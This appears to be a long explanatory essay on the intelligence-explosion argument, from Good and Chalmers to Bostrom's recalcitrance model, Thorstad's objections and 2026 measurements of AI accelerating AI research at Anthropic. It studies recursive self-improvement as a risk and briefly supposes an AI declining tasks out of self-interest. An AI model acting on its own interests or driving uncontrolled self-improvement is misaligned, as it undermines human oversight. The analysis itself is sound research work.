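However, large organisations build advanced AI systems using thousands of specialists and a great deal of computing power. A machine that beats each of those specialists individually may still be worse at AI research than all of them together, at least until somebody runs many copies of it. Good also doesn't say how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. His premises support the claim that there would be one better machine, but an explosion requires the improvements to continue and add up to something large. Whether they would is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

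### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This is much slower than the takeoffs of days or weeks that other writers have in mind.

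Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid disputes about whether a machine could really think or be conscious. A system that only acted as if it were superintelligent would change the world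 just as much.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If the method is extendible, AI+ follows by definition, so the empirical question is whether the first method to reach human level will be extendible. Chalmers thinks it will, or that it will at least help researchers find one that is. To disagree, you would have to think that human intelligence is at or near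 the limit of what is possible, or at the limit of what humans can build, and neither seems likely.

### How fast returns diminish

Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by mathematical induction. Each system creates a more intelligent one, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The argument holds if every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. He thinks the most promising objection to it is that returns diminish. A 10% improvement might lead to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

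With those numbers, even an endless series of improvements would lead to systems only about 21% more intelligent than the one that started the process. But the gains in that example shrink very quickly. The table shows what happens if the first generation is again 10% better than its makers and the percentage gain then shrinks more slowly, say from 10% to 9.9% to 9.8%. The threshold for superintelligence in the table is a hundredfold increase, one of Chalmers's examples.

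| Each gain is smaller than the last by | Total improvement, given unlimited generations | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (strict proportionality) | no limit | 49 |
| 1% | about 17,000-fold | 65 |
| 2% | about 130-fold | 144 |
| 5% | about 7-fold | never reached |
| 50% (Chalmers's example) | about 1.2-fold | never reached |

So the argument doesn't need strict proportionality, and a critic who objects that returns diminish has to say how quickly. Chalmers himself weakens the thesis in a similar way. He requires only that it hold for some type of system we can build, over a limited number of generations, and he suggests a hundred as an example.

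His positive evidence for the thesis is thin. He says that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. He adds that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet this seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is a single example, and it doesn't show how much a given increase in ability would produce.

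Chalmers admits the same difficulty about scales of intelligence that Ord raised, and restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive sense of "far more intelligent". He also shows that the argument can work without a general notion of intelligence. It can start from an ability that increases the power to create systems with more of the same ability, as programming plausibly does. If this feedback makes the ability explode, other abilities we care about will explode too if they rise with it. Whether they do is a separate question for each one. Chalmers finds the idea more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

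### What could get in the way

Chalmers sorts the obstacles by which part of the argument they block. Some would stop AI from building ever better AI. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish too quickly. Other obstacles would let the process continue but make its results uninteresting. For example, AI systems might become ever better programmers but remain poor at solving social problems or waging war.

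The remaining obstacles, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, are the defeaters. In his criticism of Chalmers's argument, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) wrote that the most serious problem is that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. That would prevent a singularity, but Chalmers's conclusion already makes an exception for such cases.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, because people or the machines themselves may choose not to build more capable AI. An AI+ might conclude that creating a more capable successor is not in its interest. He is less confident that governments would stop the research. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not prevent it, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

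In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers called proportionality the key issue, and stated it only for systems "of certain class". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes that statement and argues that researchers now need to determine the size of the returns.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a formula for the speed of the process:

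rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. The formula is hardly open to dispute, since it only defines recalcitrance as the ratio of effort to progress. Bostrom's substantive claim is that recalcitrance could be low just when AI systems start adding to the effort. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) identifies five reasons Bostrom gives for this claim and examines each in turn.

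If the first human-level AI is a copy of a human brain, engineers could quickly find ways to simplify it or copy other brains. A system could absorb far more knowledge, for example by reading the entire Library of Congress. It could run on faster hardware or more of it. A single software insight might be all that was missing. And a system whose general reasoning had improved slowly might become able to apply that reasoning to its own design.

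Bostrom also gives a numerical example. Suppose the system's capability doubles every eighteen months while human effort stays constant. Growth at a constant percentage means ever larger absolute steps, so if the effort hasn't changed, each unit must be getting easier to add, in inverse proportion to the current level. Now let the system contribute effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence, beginning at the point where it contributes as much as the humans do. Writing I for its intelligence and c for the constant human effort, this gives

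dI/dt = (c + I) × I

In this model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before eighteen months, and becomes infinite at eighteen months. If recalcitrance had stayed constant, growth would have been exponential. If it had risen in proportion to intelligence, growth would eventually have been roughly linear. Intelligence becomes infinite because the model assumes that each unit gets easier to add as the total increases, and Bostrom's evidence for that assumption is Moore's law.

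### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. It holds that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, and that the acceleration will last until these systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. It also holds that this will cause a fundamental break in human history, after which our fate will depend largely on how we interact with these systems. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

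He doubts the growth, and points out how much of it the hypothesis requires. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Fast growth also often stops, as it did with world population.

Thorstad therefore starts by placing the burden of proof on the hypothesis. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is initially implausible, so the claim requires strong evidence. This seems fair for the claim as he defines it, but it has less force against more modest claims. The choice of reference class also matters, and Yudkowsky complains that everyone who judges the singularity from the outside picks a different one. Kurzweil picks Moore's law and Hanson picks farming and industry, while one commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world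 and gave them a success rate of 0%.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made, though they might have an advantage in keeping track of a large body of knowledge.

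He also argues that some steps will be hard to speed up, and that one such step is enough to slow the whole process. He expects physical limits too. Transistors in chips are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and pushing more energy through them risks overheating. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years,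 and he expects few readers to believe that they did.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person describes only one moment, at the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. It therefore isn't evidence that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It is also unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, though they don't show that it is false.

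Thorstad accepts that copied brains, larger libraries and better hardware would all bring some improvement, but sees no reason to expect enough for an intelligence explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped only to a limited extent. He thinks the single software insight and the sudden turn to self-improvement restate the hope that an explosion will happen, since Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely. The remaining argument is based on Moore's law.

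### What the history of chips supports

Thorstad argues that Bostrom misreads the history of computing, because transistor counts do not measure intelligence and the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Economists found that the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing, and that Bostrom's own model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

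Thorstad's figures refute the assumption that effort stayed constant, but his conclusion about recalcitrance does not follow from them. He defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, whereas the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for one more doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971. At one doubling every two years, which is also the pace of Thorstad's own transistor counts, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years. By the end, eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 160,000. Bostrom overstates the case, because his assumption would require a three-million-fold fall, but recalcitrance in his sense was still going down.

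Thorstad's conclusion can still hold if, as his other point suggests, intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the transistor count. Each doubling of transistors then adds the same amount of intelligence, and the effort needed to add that amount did rise eighteenfold. The historical record therefore supports either man, depending on how intelligence relates to hardware. Chalmers faced the same problem of scale.

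The chess results don't settle it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord pointed out, so their linear growth is partly a product of the scale. Computing power is also only one of the things people improve. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 ran on about a fifth of the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and had a rating roughly 500 points higher, enough to win about 95% of the points in a match. The ratings come from different sources, so the comparison is rough. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. Since he wrote, METR's task-length measure has become the obvious candidate, although Ord's doubts about it apply here too.

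### When the researchers are part of the output

The most important reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find is the loop in Ord's model, where better AI also means more AI researchers. In all of Thorstad's examples, the researchers were human, and better drugs and bigger harvests created few, if any, additional pharmacologists or agronomists.

The eighteenfold rise in the chip figures, spread over about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last. If the researchers ran on the chips they design, every doubling would also double the research workforce, and each doubling would take only about 57% as long as the one before. In the simplest version of Solomonoff's story, where doublings don't get harder, the speed becomes infinite after four years. With the difficulty that the economists measured, reaching that point takes about four years and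 eight months.

That calculation is not good evidence that chips would improve this quickly, because it assumes that research requires only labour that runs on chips, and it ignores factories. But it does show that an explosion could happen even if ideas are getting harder to find, however well documented that trend is. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Intel. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that the company does not employ 343 million people, and notes that its research spending grew exponentially but more slowly than the power of its processors.

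Drug research looks much less promising. The number of new drugs per research dollar fell more than fortyfold, and the stock of known drugs didn't grow three-million-fold. Doubling the number of researchers each time the stock of drugs doubled would not have kept up with that rise in difficulty. Whether AI research is more like making chips or finding drugs is an empirical question that can't be settled from these two examples.

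Yudkowsky once told Kurzweil that he objected to extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman designers. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to extend a curve without asking what produces it. He takes this principle from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that an observed relationship between inflation and unemployment would shift once governments tried to exploit it. The principle applies to optimistic and pessimistic curves alike, because a century of exponential hardware growth and a century of diminishing returns to human effort both reflect how humans performed.

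### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

Yudkowsky distinguishes the possible outcomes with a number from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1, faster the higher k is. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. Without those late neutrons, but with the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

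For AI, a value below 1 gives what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units of improvement. If it adds those to the work, the result rises by about 0.1%, and the next round adds practically nothing. A value slightly above 1 gives steady growth that is faster than today's but leaves people some time to react. An explosion requires a value well above 1 and a short delay before each gain can be used to produce the next.

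Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection had no foresight and could not use the intelligence of early humans to plan the next mutation. Yet getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that if a blind process working at a steady pace kept getting good results, one that gets smarter as it goes should speed up.

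This is suggestive, but a few fossil species are weak evidence for so large a claim. The cognitive gain at each stage has no agreed unit, and Yudkowsky concedes that his comparison is greatly oversimplified. He also discusses a selection effect: on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve, nobody exists to notice. The evidence is less useful for establishing how fast AI would improve than for ruling out the extreme view that every further step in intelligence takes exponentially more effort than the last.

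He also thinks Good set the starting point too high. Natural selection produced humans even though it couldn't write a paper on computer science, so a system that is worse than human researchers in some ways might still start the process if it compensated with an enormous amount of search. But he allows that this may fail, just as mice would struggle to redesign mice. In that case, human researchers would have to keep doing most of the work until AI became good at computer science.

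### Steps that cannot be hurried

A growing research workforce does not answer Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, because twice as many researchers would still have to wait for the same factory. Yudkowsky responds that an intelligent system would look for ways around the slow steps and put its effort where the returns come quickest, so it would rewrite its software long before it built new chip factories. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the returns are reinvested every hour, the second investment grows more than six-thousandfold in a year.

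That works as long as the fast investment doesn't run out and doesn't depend on a slow one. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, examines the case in which it depends on a slow one. His paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models research as a search through hypotheses. Intelligence helps a researcher choose which hypothesis to test, but each test takes the same time no matter who runs it. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and that pick is productive with probability r. The chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)r.

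If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher with β = 0.1 chooses a productive one 19% of the time and a researcher with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so the second progresses less than five times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses become, the second researcher's advantage can't exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is 9. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose productive hypotheses needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

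The limit follows from how Luuk set up the model. Nobody knows what value of β describes a human scientist, and if it were 0.001, the limit would be close to a thousand. The model also leaves out that a more intelligent researcher might invent quicker tests or learn more from each test. It does show clearly that brilliant choices cannot make up for slow experiments. Luuk accepts that the restriction is much weaker where the experiments are purely digital. Much of AI research is digital, although a training run that occupies a data centre for weeks is still a slow experiment.

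### A large but limited jump

Thorstad's arguments are mostly about growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Chalmers says that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

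This weaker conclusion still requires AI that can do most of the work of AI research, and some room for improvement above the human level. It doesn't require proportionality to hold for long. In the table above, gains that shrink by 5% each generation add up to about a sevenfold increase, though they never come near a hundredfold one. The weaker conclusion also avoids most of the difficulties about infinities and doesn't need a scale on which "a thousand times more intelligent" makes sense.

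There is good reason to expect that machines could at least think much faster than people. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He adds that fast humans would not amount to a superintelligence, and such a mind would spend most of its time waiting for the rest of the world. The gain from this speed would therefore depend heavily on how much of the work has to wait for outside events.

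## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models in research every day, so people can partly measure how much of the work AI speeds up. The measurements bear on three claims. The first is that AI helps researchers finish a given piece of work sooner or get more of it done. The second is that a company's models improve faster than they used to. The third, and most ambitious, is that each improvement in the models speeds up the next by enough to sustain the acceleration.

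Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. A researcher whose AI assistant writes code in a tenth of the time may still wait three weeks for a training run. A company could also double its pace once and then stay at the new pace, as a factory does when it buys faster machines. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI helps, fairly good evidence that progress had accelerated at one company, and weak evidence that the acceleration would sustain itself.

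### How much AI helps the researchers

Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, sixteen experienced open-source programmers could use AI on only some of their tasks, chosen at random. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved since then, but a newer version of the experiment had problems with recruitment and measurement. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once. METR thinks AI now speeds programmers up more than before,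 but it bases this on conversations with participants.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 experiment. When METR looked at what some respondents had produced, the highest answers seemed exaggerated.

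Estimates from people who follow the companies closely were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This is a "serial" speed-up, equivalent to every engineer working 1.6 times as fast, which is worth more than having 1.6 times as many engineers.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

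In a simple model, an eightfold increase in coding productivity can translate into only a doubling of total research output. Suppose coding takes a third of a researcher's time, and researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, but only up to a point. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the one economists use most often for this, total output is then multiplied by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If coding takes half the time, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

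Kwa's conclusion depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the researcher in the first example would be only about 1.6 times as productive. There is some reason to doubt the assumption. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, includes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in a well-known coding benchmark. The finding doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's count, because that count only includes code that somebody or something had accepted.

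The largest figures come from informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had said about an older model a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

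The twelvefold figure could be right even if overall progress has sped up far less. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the overall speedup would be only 2.2 times.

METR has since tried a design that might get around the refusals, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's research notes describe a pilot from November 2026 in which each participant had eight hours of active time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. This design can only measure how much better one model is than the other, so learning how much AI helps overall would require chaining many such comparisons together.

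### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that progress itself has accelerated is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it thought too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

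METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but some disagree.

The result deserves some weight because METR had reasons to expect a different one. Progress in AI has depended on rapid growth in computing power, and research has diminishing returns, so METR thought a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. In spring 2026, Todd had similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

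The main public evidence for the doubling is an index of test results. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

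The figure depends on three models that the public has never seen, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's data, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document accompanying Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and including the newer models raised it to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that with the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and no change in pace.

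### What the index can and can't show

The confidence interval covers chance variation, but the estimate also depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices. Anthropic had the same difficulty in April when it analysed Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's earlier models. So few models came after the change in trend that moving its start by one model more than doubled the estimate. If the new trend began with Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

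METR also got a smaller figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's early models may have scored below their true ability, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If so, some of the doubling would reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and we shouldn't expect the same acceleration across the industry.

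The index also measures some kinds of ability much better than others. Most of its tasks have checkable answers, as programming and mathematics problems do. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so the models may improve faster there than at work with no clear right answer, such as deciding which research idea deserves a month of computing time. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but it also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

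Ord's difficulty with scales of intelligence also applies to this index, though less severely. A point on the index has no natural meaning, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't mean improving twice as much. Converting points into years of past progress helps, because it only requires knowing how long a rise of that size used to take. But no model had reached the scores of 2026 before 2026, so the conversion assumes that the old trend would have continued at those levels.

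### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up without help from AI assistants, for example by hiring better people, getting more chips or having a lucky idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae reports METR's rough estimate as 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

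If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra contribution. AI would therefore have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives a research speed-up of about 1.2 if the overall acceleration was only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3. The 80% share could also be wrong. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so its total contribution is probably somewhat larger.

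Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by making contributions on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that the loop could begin before AI can do everything a researcher does. It also addresses an objection METR (2026) raised in May, that one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

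### The evidence nobody outside can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from METR's public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than it should for a question this important. Even the researchers at both organisations, who had seen the evidence, were unsure how to interpret it.

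The removals are harder to accept because of Anthropic's August report on risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic publicly described a considerable speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

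These figures are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the number 2 mattered because it appears in Anthropic's safety rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

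Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

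McCandlish's argument has some force, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous for the same reason that the acceleration is. But it also means that outsiders will see less of the evidence as it becomes more important. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. A report of fast progress could attract investors or alarm regulators, so it's hard to guess whether the company would prefer the figure to be too high or too low. METR's access is therefore valuable, even though most readers can't verify what it found.

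### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

We can't tell from one year of data whether the pace is still rising. If Anthropic's pace had jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would have made 1.9 years of progress at the old rate by a year later. It would have made the same progress if the pace had instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old one over that year. The two paths would be furthest apart halfway through the year, by about 3.5 points on the index, and a single new model can raise the company's best score by more than that. But if both patterns continued, the following year would bring 1.9 years of progress at the old rate in the first case and 3.7 in the second.

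Even a steadily rising pace wouldn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic has also been spending more on chips and staff, and progress might level off if that spending stopped growing. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if better AI alone supplied enough extra research effort to keep it going.

METR reports no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will speed up even more. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it may have missed something important. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

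Forecasters who extend current trends get early dates for automated AI research. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI research without human involvement less than a year away, and he quotes Todd's estimate that AI could be close to doing all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. In a simple model that Kwa published earlier, in February 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032. These dates differ by about five years, and they cover only when AI could do the research, not how much faster progress would then become.

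Researchers disagree most about that question. For a study published in 2026, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. People at the companies see more of the unpublished evidence, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so the split doesn't show which side is right.

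A more promising approach is to identify the quantities that decide the matter and then try to measure them. Tom Cunningham and co-authors do this in a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. METR's July 2026 summary of the paper separates the question of how AI may accelerate AI research from the question of whether the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself.

### Returns to research effort

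In the growth model adapted from Jones, when computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, progress accelerates if and only if λ/β is above 1. Here λ is the payoff to extra research labour, and β is the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

Over the long run, each time research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles λ/β times. Researchers can therefore estimate this ratio from the past by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, the ratio would be about 1.6. If efficiency doubled while effort tripled, it would be about 0.6. Small errors in measuring either quantity can therefore change the prediction from a fizzle to an explosion. Nobody is sure how to measure research effort, and the number of researchers, their pay and the computing power they use have all grown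 at different rates.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed estimates of this kind in a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and concluded that the feedback loop could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns without more chips. In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a median of 1.2. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio is above 1 is about 58%.

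The next table shows how much the exact value matters. It assumes that λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles their output, and that computing power never limits them. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Ratio λ/β | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 1,500 years |
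| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | just over 6 months |
| 3.6 | 39% less time | about 2.5 months |

A ratio below 1 rules out an explosion, but AI could still improve a great deal. With a ratio of 0.9, each doubling takes only about 8% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, ten take a little over fourteen months. The initial speed-up would matter long before the process slowed down. A ratio of 1.2 today wouldn't lead to unlimited growth either, because the easy improvements will eventually run out and the ratio will fall. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

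METR's evidence can't determine the ratio, because people still do much of the work at Anthropic and the company keeps adding computing power. The acceleration shows that AI labour contributes to research, but not whether the next doubling of software efficiency would come faster if everything else stayed the same.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments and for running the AI systems that help them. A million automated researchers would be of little use if each had to wait years to run an experiment. Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for computers and human labour. Here it measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

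Suppose labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power stays the same. Research output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If it is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and adding more labour can never raise it beyond double. In that case, the value of λ/β hardly matters, because the lack of computing power for experiments limits the feedback loop first.

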